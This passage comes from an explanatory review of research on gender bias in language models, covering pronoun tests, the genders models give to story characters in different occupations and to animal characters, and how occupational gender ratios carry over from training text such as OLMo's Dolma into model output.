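The question "who was late?" also encourages a single answer, even though the models were free to say that they couldn't tell. Other tests don't allow that response. Marcuzzi and colleagues also asked about people whose role the text leaves open, but without "unknown" as a possible answer. On gender, the five models then chose the stereotypical answer 53% to 62% of the time. A forced choice shows which way a model leans, but not how often it would give a definite answer if it could decline.

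Forced choices also reflect model tendencies unrelated to gender. In *UNQOVERing Stereotyping Biases via Underspecified Questions*, Li, Khot and colleagues (2020) gave a question-answering model a text stating only that Gerald and Jennifer live in the same city. The table shows the model's score for each person as the answer.

| Question | First name in the text | Gerald | Jennifer |
|---|---|---|---|
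| Who was a hunter? | Gerald | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Who was a hunter? | Jennifer | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Who can never be a hunter? | Gerald | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Who can never be a hunter? | Jennifer | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The model associates hunting with the man, Gerald, although the top row alone suggests the opposite. Swapping the names reverses the model's answer, and in the original order it picks Jennifer even when asked who can never be a hunter. Li and colleagues therefore average the scores over both orders and subtract the average for the negative question. The result is 0.40 − 0.235 = 0.165 for Gerald and 0.59 − 0.74 = −0.15 for Jennifer.

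Kumar and colleagues controlled for order in their templates by presenting "he" and "she" in both orders, but a preceding sentence about someone else still changed the models' choices. Results from isolated sentences may therefore be a poor guide to what a model does in the middle of a document.

### When the noun states the gender

In German, the noun usually shows a person's gender. A male vet is "der Tierarzt" and a female vet is "die Tierärztin". In *GRUFF*, Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) tested seven models on German texts like those Trinley and colleagues used. The model must use one person's pronoun again after reading about another person. The models chose among four pronouns: "er" (he), "sie" (she) and two newer ones, "xier" and "en".

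When the sentence stood alone, the models almost always matched "er" to masculine nouns and "sie" to feminine ones. They almost never chose "xier" or "en" for gender-neutral nouns unless the text had already used that pronoun. Adding sentences about another person sharply lowered accuracy, as it does in English. Averaged over texts with and without such sentences, accuracy was 67% for "er", 63% for "sie", 67% for "xier" and 23% for "en". The difference between "er" and "sie" was not statistically significant.

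Mewes and colleagues also looked for jobs where models chose a pronoun that contradicted the noun. The models overused a masculine pronoun for hairdressers and chefs, and a feminine one for cashiers and brokers. The results for hairdressers and brokers go against the usual stereotypes. A model's ranking of jobs in one grammatical case didn't correlate significantly with its ranking in another, so these results show little sign of a stable stereotype.

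The researchers suggest that the gendered nouns leave less room for stereotypes. This is plausible, but the nouns also specify the person's gender, which the English tests leave open. A German writer who describes a doctor of unknown gender must choose between "Arzt" and "Ärztin", and a stereotype could affect that choice. *GRUFF* doesn't test this. It also doesn't include chat assistants, which might behave differently.

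### Sentences without gendered words

If occupational associations were the only cause of models' preferences, models would have no preference in sentences without such associations. UnStereoEval, the method in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, tests this. It keeps a sentence only if none of its words has a strong association with "he" or "she" in the Pile, as measured by δ. The researchers filtered WinoBias and Winogender this way and had ChatGPT write thousands of new sentences based on a set of 500 words with weak associations.

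The researchers then compared the probability a model gave each sentence with "he" and with "she". A model counted as neutral on a sentence if neither version was more than 1.65 times as likely as the other. The 28 models were neutral on only 9% to 41% of the sentences. Of the 28, 22 preferred "We appreciate that he's here" to the same sentence with "she".

On the shortest of the new sentences, filtering more strictly by tightening the limit on δ changed the share of neutral results by at most 1.3 percentage points. Larger models weren't consistently more neutral, and neither were models trained on text without duplicates. The researchers conclude that the preferences may not be a simple effect of the training data.

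That conclusion is too strong for part of the evidence. Filtering by δ removes associations but not the overall pronoun ratio. A model that reproduced the Pile's ratio would prefer "he" by 2.4 to 1 in a sentence with no associations, and would fail the test. The filter is also loose. If δ is in natural logarithms, the strictest limit of 0.65 still allows a word that shifts the odds by a factor of 1.9, which is more than the factor of 1.65 that counts as neutral.

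The overall pronoun ratio can therefore account for much of the male lean in the filtered WinoBias and Winogender sentences. In both sets, the larger models preferred "he" in more sentences than "she", by a margin of more than 40 percentage points. Occupational associations can't be the whole cause, because the filter had removed the words with the strongest associations.

Neither factor easily explains the results on the new sentences. The largest Pythia model, trained on the Pile, favored "she" more often than "he" in all three sets of new sentences, but strongly favored "he" in the filtered WinoBias sentences. OLMo and MPT models showed the same pattern, while OPT and Mixtral favored "he" in every set. Combinations of words may have associations that the individual words lack, or ChatGPT's sentences may resemble kinds of text with more women in them. The researchers searched the sentences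 for hidden cues and found no obvious pattern.

These results do not weaken the evidence for occupational associations, because they concern only the preferences that remain after the filter removes strongly gendered jobs.

### Is "she" for a nurse a mistake?

When a sentence settles who a pronoun refers to, as in WinoBias, an answer based on the stereotype is wrong. People disagree about cases where the text leaves gender open. In the labour statistics behind WinoBias, 90% of nurses are women, so a model that writes "she" for an unknown nurse will usually be right. One view is that this guess is ordinary probabilistic reasoning, and that a model that ignored the statistic would be less accurate.

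Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested how models treat such reasoning. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman work at the same hospital, and that one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The median estimate that the man was the doctor was 73% for GPT-4o and about 67% for Claude. The models then learned that one of the two, in some sessions the man and in others the woman, had recently performed surgery. Bayes' rule gives the new odds that this person is the doctor:

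new odds = old odds × P(surgery | doctor) / P(surgery | nurse)

The models almost always assigned zero probability to a nurse performing surgery, which implies that the person who operated was certainly the doctor. Their new estimates were close to that certainty.

In another experiment, the models made similar estimates about a pilot and a flight attendant. The experiment then described a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and a "Person X" who said the man was more likely to be a doctor. The models rated this statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness. GPT-4o's median was 2 on every scale and Claude's was 1, while people in an earlier study had given medians of 3 to 4. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used the same kind of reasoning.

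The charge is weaker than it looks, because both people had operated. If nurses never perform surgery, as the models answered in the hospital experiment, then both people are certainly doctors, and Person X is wrong that the man is more likely to be one. But if 20% of doctors and 1% of nurses perform surgery, having operated multiplies the odds of being a doctor by 20. A man's chance of being a doctor would then rise from 50% to 95%, and a woman's from 20% to 83%, so Person X would be right. People in the earlier study tended to think that some nurses operate, so the statement fit their beliefs better than it fit the models' answers. The models' low accuracy ratings are consistent with their estimates, but that alone doesn't explain why Claude gave the lowest possible fairness rating every time.

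Even a sound estimate doesn't justify stating the more likely gender as a fact. Unlike "There is a 73% chance that the man is the doctor", the sentence "The doctor finished his round" doesn't show how uncertain the claim is, so a reader may reasonably assume that the writer knew the doctor was a man. Kotek and colleagues similarly think that when a sentence is ambiguous, a model should acknowledge the ambiguity instead of naming one person without qualification.

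The models' guesses don't follow employment statistics closely either. In the WinoBias figures, 38% of physicians and 90% of nurses are women. If the models followed these figures in a sentence about a doctor and a nurse, "she" would favour the nurse by 90 to 38, or 2.4 to 1, and "he" would favour the doctor by 62 to 10, or 6.2 to 1. In the 2023 study, however, the feminine pronoun had the stronger effect. The comparison is rough because that study averaged over 15 pairs of jobs, but the result fits text that underrepresents women better than it fits the workforce. Women were also underrepresented in the web news that Rudinger and colleagues used, where they made up only 9% of mentions of doctors.

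A model that always guesses the majority gender makes all its mistakes about the minority. If it writes "she" for 1,000 nurses, it will be right for 900 and wrong for the 100 who are men. It can avoid guessing by repeating "the nurse" or using "they".

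## Stories about people at work and about talking animals

A model may answer a question such as "Who was late, the doctor or the nurse?" differently from how it writes ordinary text, because the question looks like a test of gender bias. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) therefore asked models for the opening of a story in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, including the full name of a main character with a given job. The request didn't mention gender or offer a choice of answers. Each story came from a separate conversation, so the gender of earlier characters couldn't affect the next one.

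Short tests may also poorly predict bias in longer writing. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lum and colleagues that found no significant correlation between results on standard bias tests and bias in realistic tasks such as writing bedtime stories.

Gender is harder to score in free writing because a "she" in a story about a lawyer might be the lawyer's client, and some stories are in the first person. Chen and colleagues instead used software that estimates whether the main character's name usually belongs to a woman or a man. Its results matched human labels for 98.8% of a sample of 3,000 stories. This method can't detect non-binary characters. The researchers also asked for a full name, which gives almost every character a gender, so the study can't show how often a model would have left gender unspecified.

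### Women in most of the jobs

Chen and colleagues collected 79,500 stories, 75 for each of 106 occupations from each of ten models. The models, all from 2024 or early 2025, were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, four versions of Google's Gemini, three sizes of Google's downloadable Gemma 2, and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B.

Women typically made up between 65% and just over 80% of a model's main characters. They were at least 80% of the characters in 35 of the occupations, while men were at least 80% in only 5. The 35 are presumably the occupations where women reached 80% in all ten models, because in each individual model they reached it in more than half of the occupations. In the labour force, men hold 47% of the jobs in the median occupation on the list.

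Chen and colleagues compared the stories with US labour statistics and with stereotype ratings that Kennison and Trofe published in 2003. Their first measure, the average deviation, is how far the share of men in a model's stories is above or below each of these benchmarks, averaged over all 106 occupations. For example, if 60% of real lawyers are men but only 15% of a model's lawyers are, the deviation for lawyers is 15 − 60 = −45 percentage points.

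The second measure, Kendall's tau, ignores the level and compares only the order. It pairs lawyers with each of the other 105 occupations in turn. If men are more common among real lawyers than among real nurses, and also more common among the model's lawyers than among its nurses, the pair agrees. It would agree even if the model made 15% of the lawyers men and 1% of the nurses. After doing this for every occupation, one computes

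tau = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and a tau of 0 means that as many pairs disagree as agree. The table gives both measures for six of the ten models.

| Model | Tau with labour force | Tau with ratings | Average deviation from labour force (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.74 | −14.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.70 | −20.0 |
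| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.56 | 0.64 | −29.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.64 | −19.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.57 | −19.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.34 | 0.46 | −17.5 |

In all ten models' stories, the share of men was lower than in the labour force, and even further below what the ratings would suggest. The occupations still kept much of their familiar order from most to least male, as in the earlier worked example.

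The order matched the ratings better than the labour force in every model, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that models follow people's perceptions more than the facts. But the difference is small. Excluding ties, the average model agreed with the ratings on about 82% of the pairs and with the labour force on about 78%. The labour statistics are also coarser than the ratings, for example grouping writers and authors together where the ratings separate them. Coarser figures would lower the agreement with the labour force even for a model that had no preference for stereotypes over facts.

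### Software engineers and farmers

Other studies from the same period found more women too, but the increase varied widely by occupation. *Evaluating Gender, Racial, and Age Biases in Large Language Models* (Mirza, Kulkarni and Jadhav, 2024) had four models from 2024 write 100 stories about each of 20 occupations. In the United States, 80% of software engineers and 69% of chief executives are men. In the stories, Claude 3 Opus made none of them men, and Gemini 1.5 Pro made 1% of software engineers and 6% of chief executives men. But Claude made every farmer and butcher a man, although more than a quarter of real farmers and butchers are women. The prompt asked for "an inspiring story", which may have affected who appeared in it.

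Women make up a smaller share of software engineers than of farmers in the real labour force, but in the models' stories they make up a larger share of software engineers than of farmers. A uniform increase in women across occupations would have kept the real order. Either the models had learned associations that differ from the labour force, or something in their training added women to professional jobs but not to manual ones.

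In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) found the same division when they asked 2024 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B for personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations. Women outnumbered men on average, even across occupations that men dominate in reality, but women's share hardly changed for technicians, plumbers, janitors and carpenters.

Many models also give almost every worker in a job the same gender. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) collected over 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 occupations from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, models from 2023 to 2025. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral each gave every worker the same gender, while GPT-4 did so for 99% of workers and Gemini for 89%. The form for each profile had a field for gender, so the test was less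 disguised than one that asks for a story.

In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the gender that the model usually gave its characters was the opposite of the real majority. In 20 of those, the model produced mostly women where the real majority is male. Women are 23% of chefs in the United States, but they were between 59% and 100% of the chefs that the four models produced. Gemini made 78% of its engineers women, compared with 15% in the labour force.

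The study is less clear about whether models favor men or women overall. Van der Linden and colleagues found women modestly over-represented when they averaged over occupations, but their pooled regression puts women 6 points below their real share in a typical occupation. These results can both be true if models exaggerate majorities. Stories about a job that is 36% female may then include almost no women, while stories about some mostly female jobs include only women. The average share of women across jobs therefore poorly describes the stories about any one job.

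### The comparison with GPT-2

Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the surplus of women, because developers may have overcorrected for a male bias. To test this, they gave the same task to GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model without post-training, and 82% of its protagonists were men.

GPT-2 XL and GPT-4o differ in much more than post-training. GPT-2 XL is far smaller, is about five years older and was trained on different text. It also doesn't reliably follow instructions, so it may have continued the request in ways that a later model wouldn't. Its result is close to what its training text alone would predict. Tan and Celis counted the sentences with "he" or "she" in a sample of that text, and about 76% had "he". The GPT-2 XL result therefore shows what a model trained on one older body of text produced, but not what GPT-4o would have written before its post-training.

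Both OpenAI models that Mickel and colleagues compared had post-training, but in male-dominated occupations GPT-3.5 often produced few women, while GPT-4o mini more often produced a majority of women. The presence of post-training therefore can't explain the difference, though a change in the kind of post-training might. Mickel and colleagues also point out that the share of women rose in jobs that women already dominate, where an effort to make the genders equal should have lowered it. Citing personal communication, they say they believe developers already knew about the surplus of women.

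A better test compares one model before and after post-training. Gadhia and colleagues did this with OLMo 3 and found that post-training increased the share of women, but that the base model already gave nearly every occupation a higher share of women than it has in the labour force.

### Bears, birds and cats

Stories about animals give the opposite result. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a story in which a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit says it must go to a farm, kitchen, river or store and then arrives there. The prompt did not indicate the animal's gender. The researchers used software to identify which pronouns in the continuation referred to the animal, and checked the software's output against 200 stories they had labelled by hand.

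Across 23,800 stories, 9,673 of the animals (40.6%) were masculine and 513 (2.2%) were feminine. The rest were called "it" or had no pronoun, as in "the pig saw a group of frogs". Just over half of the feminine characters were cats. Of 3,400 bears, 8 were feminine.

Animals in human writing are mostly male as well. Melanie Walsh, who co-wrote the study, had earlier worked with The Pudding, a data-journalism site, to count the animals in 300 popular children's books. Most of the 13 most common animals were usually male, and frogs and wolves were "he" more than 90% of the time, according to the University of Washington (2026). Cats, ducks and birds were female slightly more often than male. Finkley and colleagues cite research on twentieth-century children's books in which female human characters became steadily more common but female animal characters did not.

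The same project had 1,327 people complete a nearly identical story, after telling them it was a study of "predictive tendencies". Of their animals, 39.9% were masculine and 13.4% were feminine. Finkley and colleagues conclude from these figures that the models were six times less likely than people to make a character feminine.

People saw only the version with the river, however, and the models wrote somewhat differently about rivers than about the other places. A fairer comparison uses only the models' river stories:

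| Writer | Masculine | Feminine | "It", "they" or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, river | 39.9% | 13.4% | 46.7% |
| Models, river | 31.6% | 2.8% | 65.6% |
| Models, all four places | 40.6% | 2.2% | 57.2% |

In matching stories, the models included fewer masculine animals than people did, and roughly one-fifth as many feminine ones. Among animals given a gender, people included roughly three masculine characters for each feminine one, and the models roughly eleven. The people were volunteers recruited from the site's readers, so other writers might have a different ratio, but it would have to be very different to match the models' ratio.

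The six models also differ greatly from one another. The last column below gives the feminine share of the animals that had a gender.

| Model | Masculine | Feminine | Neither | Feminine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B (2025) | 11.5% | 3.2% | 85.3% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (2025) | 27.9% | 0.2% | 71.9% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 34.3% | 3.8% | 62.0% | 10% |
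| GPT-4o (2024) | 40.2% | 2.8% | 57.0% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 62.7% | 1.7% | 35.6% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 (2025) | 65.2% | 1.8% | 33.0% | 3% |

GPT-5.1 made more of the animals masculine than GPT-4o did, so a newer model from the same company doesn't necessarily lean less male. Claude was the only model to produce at least one feminine character for each of the seven animals. Neither the place nor the temperature setting made much difference overall. The kitchen had fewer feminine characters than the river, though one might expect it to have more.

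Only two of the models' stories used "they" for a single animal, compared with about 3% of the stories that people wrote, according to the University of Washington. The models' neutral characters were therefore nearly all "it" or "the bird", and hardly any had a pronoun that suggested a non-binary person.

### Why the two results differ

Both studies tested GPT-4o, which made most of the workers women and almost none of the animals feminine. The difference in results must therefore come largely from the requests rather than from differences between the models tested.

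Finkley and colleagues expected something like this before the experiment, because they hypothesised that developers had adjusted their models for stories about doctors and flight attendants, which have attracted a lot of criticism, but not for stories about bears. They also speculate that developers use neutral wording to avoid gender bias when the gender is unclear. Most of the companies don't publish enough about their training to confirm either idea.

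The text that models learn from could also explain much of the difference. If animal characters in books are mostly male, a model that learned from those books would write mostly male animals without any adjustment by its developer. Neutral wording needs no special explanation either, since "it" is ordinary English for an animal and people avoided gender in almost half of their stories. A developer who wanted inclusive wording would presumably encourage "they", which the models hardly ever used. But the training text doesn't explain why the models were so much less likely than people to choose "she".

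The form of the request also matters. Chen and colleagues asked for a full name, which nearly always implies a gender, while an animal in a three-sentence story can be called just "the mouse". Asking for a named mouse and an unnamed lawyer would help separate the effect of the name from the effect of the species. Finkley and colleagues note that they didn't compare animals with human characters directly. Running the animal prompt on OLMo 3 before and after post-training would test whether the developers' post-training contributed to the result, at least for one model.

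### How the stories describe women and men

A model can write about as many women as men and still describe them differently. Mickel and colleagues tested this with biographies for which the prompt left the gender open. For each occupation, such as doctor, they found the words that were significantly more common in biographies of one gender than the other. They then did the same for biographies where the prompt specified a woman or a man, which gave them two reference lists.

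Their score uses word vectors to measure how close the words in the first set are to each reference list:

score = average distance to the nearest word on the women's list − average distance to the nearest word on the men's list

A negative score means the words resemble those the model uses when told to describe a woman. If "compassionate" is 0.3 from the nearest word on the women's list and 0.7 from the nearest on the men's, it contributes −0.4. The researchers removed pronouns first, since those would differ anyway.

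Women's biographies had statistically significantly lower scores than men's in all three models. On average, the difference was larger in GPT-4o mini than in the older GPT-3.5, although the newer model wrote about more women. Words for care, empathy and appearance were typical of women in more occupations than they were of men, and different sports were typical of women and men. Words for family were more typical of men, which is the reverse of the stereotype.

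The scores may be somewhat inflated, because word vectors contain their own gender associations, as with "receptionist" and "softball". The lists of typical words don't have this problem, since they depend only on how often each word occurs. Mickel and colleagues conclude that adding women to the output can multiply stereotypes, because each additional woman is described in the usual stereotyped way.

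Studies that state the character's gender in the prompt also find differences. *Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) found that models gave the protagonists of children's stories 55% more attributes related to appearance when the prompt described a girl than when it described a boy. It also found that stories about non-Western children emphasized heritage, tradition and family far more than stories about Western children.

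Muthukumarana and colleagues varied the gender of the child hearing the story. They analysed 62,873 bedtime stories that 16 models, including Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1 from 2025, wrote as if a parent, aunt or other adult were telling them to a daughter or a son. Stories for sons had 8.5% more words for agency (ability and determination to act) and 6.7% fewer for communion (warmth and connection with others) than stories for daughters.

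This is bias in speaking to someone, though part of it may come from the topic if a story for a daughter is more likely to have a heroine. The word counts covered all the characters together, so they can't separate the two effects. The effect is small in any one story. Agency words rose from 32.1 to 34.9 per 1,000, or about one extra word in every two or three bedtime stories of this length. But all 15 models with enough usable stories shifted from communion toward agency for sons, though in one the shift was too small to be sure of.

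A person's job can affect how favourably a story presents them far more than their gender does. Gadhia and colleagues used a classifier to score what they call regard, the social standing that a text gives a person. When the prompt to OLMo 3's base model stated the person's gender, women scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than men. Teachers, who scored highest of all the jobs, were 2.15 standard deviations above mechanics, who scored lowest. A model that mostly writes about female teachers and male mechanics will therefore give women higher regard on average, even if it treats women and men in the same job alike.

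### Neutral, equal or realistic

Researchers disagree about what a model should do when a request doesn't specify gender. Kotek and colleagues count it as an error when a model adds a gender while rewriting text, since the person may be real and the model may get the gender wrong. That argument is weaker for fiction, because an invented bear has no actual gender to get wrong.

Finkley and colleagues argue against neutrality as the usual answer in stories because they are concerned that it removes female characters while masculine ones remain. They want models to spread genders more evenly, with neutral characters as one possibility among several. More generally, *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) counts the failure to represent a group at all as a harm in itself, because such an omission treats the group as invisible or nonexistent.

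The animal stories only partly support this argument. In the river stories written by people, 53.3% of the animals had a gender and 13.4% were feminine. In the models' stories, 34.4% had a gender and 2.8% were feminine. If the models had written fewer gendered animals but kept people's ratio of feminine to masculine, 8.6% would have been feminine. Neutral wording would then account for the fall from 13.4% to 8.6%, and choosing "he" more often when giving an animal a gender would account for the larger fall from 8.6% to 2.8%. Neutral wording could account for more if it mainly replaced characters who would otherwise have been feminine.

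The differences between models also don't suggest that neutral wording causes the low share of feminine animals. OLMo 3 was the most neutral of the six models, yet 22% of its gendered animals were feminine, close to the 25% in people's stories. Mistral was the next most neutral and wrote almost no feminine animals. A developer could therefore keep neutral wording and still correct the ratio of feminine to masculine characters among those given a gender.

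Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, argue for giving demographic groups equal shares of the characters. In their view, matching each group's real share would preserve historical disadvantages, while equal shares make under-represented groups visible. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo, models from 2023 and 2024, write stories about 25 broad occupational groups. Overall, women were 51.5% of the characters in each model's stories, only three points more than men.

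That result may differ from the large surplus of women in other studies because the request was very different. Dimgba and colleagues asked for 24 stories at once and told the model to give each character a gender and an ethnicity, so the model could balance the characters within the list. The three models produced exactly 12 women and 12 men in 29 of 75 lists, or 39%, compared with the 16% expected if each gender were chosen by an independent coin toss. Van der Linden and colleagues made every request separately to prevent this kind of balancing.

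Asking for "an equal and balanced proportion" raised the number of occupational groups with an exactly even split from 8 to 21 out of 25 for Llama and from 11 to 16 for Claude, but only from 10 to 11 for GPT-4 Turbo. Dimgba and colleagues then added the model's own explanation of its earlier choices to the prompt. The number rose again for Claude, to 21, but fell to 8 for GPT-4 Turbo, with women in the majority in the other 17 groups.

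Matching the gender balance of the labour force is useful when invented people stand in for real ones. Designers and companies research their customers with generated personas, and a product team that sees only female chefs will have a false picture of chefs. Chen and colleagues also warn that stories with too many women could create a new stereotype about who does a job. But van der Linden and colleagues caution that outputs matching the labour force can make existing inequality seem natural, and they treat the statistics as a description, not an ideal. Labour statistics also can't be used to judge stories about talking animals.

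Equal and realistic shares of men and women are both targets for a large set of stories, but most users ask for only one story. A model that makes every engineer a woman and every electrician a man might come close to an equal split overall, yet everyone who asks for a story about an engineer would get a woman. To meet either target within an occupation, a model has to vary the character's gender from one request to the next, and the models that van der Linden and colleagues tested seldom did.

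Stories with equal gender shares can also have large ethnic gaps. Dimgba and colleagues compared the stories they collected with equal shares for each ethnic group, and found too many people of Asian and Pacific Islander descent and too few of African and Hispanic descent. Van der Linden and colleagues compared their results with the labour force and found Hispanic workers over-represented by 17 points. The two studies therefore disagree about whether models show too many or too few Hispanic people, but both found too few Black people. By either comparison, the results vary widely by occupation. Gemini 2.5 came close to the labour force's racial variety in the average occupation, but it made 99.9% of its housekeepers Hispanic.

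## From training text to output: tracing and retraining

Few AI companies publish the text their models learn from, so most studies can only measure the output. The Allen Institute for AI released its first OLMo model together with Dolma, the collection of about three trillion words and word pieces that the model's training text came from. Researchers can therefore trace a job's gender balance from the text to the finished assistant. They can also change the text, repeat part of the training and see whether the output changes, which is a stronger test of cause than tracing alone.

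### Tracing 220 jobs

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, collected up to 100,000 Dolma documents for each of 220 occupations. They looked for sentences containing both the job title and a gendered word, such as "she" or "husband". Only 28 of the jobs appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Homemakers had the highest female share, at 85%. Overall, women's share of the jobs in the text was smaller than their share of the US labour force.

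The researchers then had three versions of OLMo write about the same jobs: the base model, a version trained on example answers, and a version trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each version got 23 prompts per job and wrote 50 responses to each prompt under each of four sampling settings. That makes about a million responses per version and over three million in all.

For each job, Thaler and colleagues measured how far women's share was from an even split, then averaged over the jobs:

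score = average of |women's share − 0.5|

A job that is 25% female scores 0.25, and the highest possible score is 0.5. They also computed how much women's share rose or fell from Dolma to the responses.

| | Average distance from an even split | Average change in women's share (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | |
| Base model | 0.35 | −8.5 |
| After example answers | 0.21 | +10.5 |
| After preferred and rejected answers | 0.25 | +27.1 |

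The final model reversed the gender balance of its training text for many jobs, although the distances alone suggest that it returned to that balance. The distance ignores direction, so 25% women and 75% women get the same score. An average distance of 0.25 means that women's average share in Dolma was at least 25%, and a rise of 27 points brings it above 50%.

The reversal is clearest in architecture and engineering, where women's share rose from about 19% in the text to about 70% in the final model's responses, while the score fell only from 0.31 to 0.20. Construction jobs stayed mostly male, with women's share rising from about 13% to about 23%. Stories about jobs show the same division between professional and manual work.

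Sector scores can also be misleading because the jobs are apparently pooled before the distance from an even split is measured, so female homemakers and male janitors cancel out. Cleaning jobs score only 0.02 in Dolma, although homemakers, one of the four jobs in the sector, score 0.35. If the sector score were the average of the four jobs' distances, homemakers alone would bring it to at least 0.09.

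Jobs with more women in Dolma, the training text, also had more women in the base model's responses. This correlation was strong and held across prompts and sampling settings, but it was moderate to low after post-training. Sampling settings and prompt type explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share for any version of the model.

### What the post-training data contained

The example answers were more balanced than Dolma, but men still predominated. In sentences that mentioned a job, 61% of the gendered words were male. The male share was highest for computing and mathematics, at 72%. For installation and repair, which has a heavily male workforce, 52% of the gendered words were female.

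The pairs of preferred and rejected answers also leaned male, with an average imbalance of 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. A model that only imitated the preferred answers would therefore still write about more men than women. But this kind of training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If the rejected answers are more male, the model can learn to write about men less often, and nothing in the comparison stops this shift at an even split. Thaler and colleagues likewise suggest that the rejected answers pushed the model toward women, but this explanation is untested because they didn't retrain the model without those pairs.

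A difference in prompts also weakens the comparison between the base model and the later versions. The base model got unfinished sentences, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", while the later versions got requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber". A request for a specific person calls for a name and a gender, but the unfinished sentence can continue with a list of tasks. Some of the rise in women's share may therefore come from the change of prompt. The two later versions got the same prompts, so the rise from 10.5 to 27.1 points between them is better evidence that training had an effect.

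Unlike this base model, the one for OLMo 3 already over-represented women compared with the labour force, as Gadhia and colleagues found.

### When amplification comes from the comparison

Women's share was 8.5 points lower in the base model's responses than in Dolma, which Thaler and colleagues interpret as amplification. Some of this gap could come from how they counted. In Dolma they counted gendered words sentence by sentence, but they kept only the responses whose gendered words were all male or all female.

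Discarding mixed responses can enlarge a majority even if the model copies its text perfectly. Suppose a quarter of the workers are women, and half of the responses also mention a second person, who is a woman a quarter of the time. Out of 1,000 responses:

- 250 have a female worker, and 156 of these mention no man
- 750 have a male worker, and 656 of these mention no woman

Women then make up 156 of the 812 remaining workers, or 19%. The drop from 25% would look like amplification, even though the model had changed nothing. How much this contributed to the measured gap depends on how often OLMo's responses mention a second person.

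The sentences in Dolma also differ from the prompts. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied this problem with Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Its training set is public and consists of pictures with captions. The researchers generated 500 pictures for each of 62 jobs and each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They then used software to classify the people in the generated and training pictures as women or men. Their measure is

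amplification = |women's % in generated pictures − 50| − |women's % in training pictures − 50|

Women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those in the generated ones. The generated pictures were therefore 15 points further from an even split, and this difference is the amplification. But some training captions state the person's gender, and the prompts never do. Among training pictures whose captions leave gender out, women were also 10% of the engineers, so there is no amplification when the generated pictures are compared with those.

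The captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, giving it for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. A prompt for "a mechanic" resembles the captions that leave gender out, so even a model that had learned the captions perfectly would draw a smaller share of women than appears among all the mechanics in the training pictures.

Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with training captions that were progressively more like the prompts.

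| Training pictures used for comparison | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the job | 12.6 |
| Captions that don't state gender | 8.7 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.8 |
| Similar captions that don't state gender | 4.4 |

With the training captions themselves as prompts, amplification fell to 0.7 points. That figure understates the amplification, because more than half of the captions state a gender and the model's output nearly always matches it. For captions that don't state a gender, amplification was 2.1 points.

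Most, but not all, of the apparent amplification therefore came from comparing unlike texts. For the prompt "A portrait photo of", 8.7 points of amplification remained after both adjustments. The wording of a prompt can also change which gender appears more often. Attorneys were mostly men in portrait photos but mostly women in photos "at work".

Their measure also excludes any job that leans male in the training pictures and female in the generated ones, or the reverse. This hardly matters for a model that mainly exaggerates the leanings in its data, but for the final version of OLMo it would exclude engineer and many other jobs whose lean had reversed.

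Dolma probably has the same problem as the captions. Thaler and colleagues' word list includes "male" as well as pronouns, so phrases like "male nurse" would bring the count for a job closer to an even split. Their prompts contain no such phrases. Comparing the responses only with sentences in which the job title has no word like "male" attached would give a fairer and probably smaller estimate of amplification.

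The proportions in the text don't fully determine the output either. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) describes pairs of models trained on the same text. One model in each pair learned to predict the next word, and the other learned to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. Both kinds leaned strongly male on Winogender sentences, but the models that fill in blanks chose neutral pronouns more often and female ones less often. The text can't have caused this gap, though each kind was tested slightly differently, which may have contributed to it.

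A model may also have better evidence of gender than the form a word usually takes. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined speech-translation models whose training data leaned masculine. One model produced a feminine form in 197 of the cases studied, and in 173 of these the masculine form of that word was more common in the training data. If the model had always picked the more common form, it would have written the masculine in all 173.

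### Replacing "he" at the end of training

Tracing can show that jobs more often held by women in the training text are also more often held by women in the output. But jobs differ in many other ways, such as how often they are written about and in what kind of text, and any of these could affect the pronoun. Retraining can isolate one cause by changing only the pronouns in the training text.

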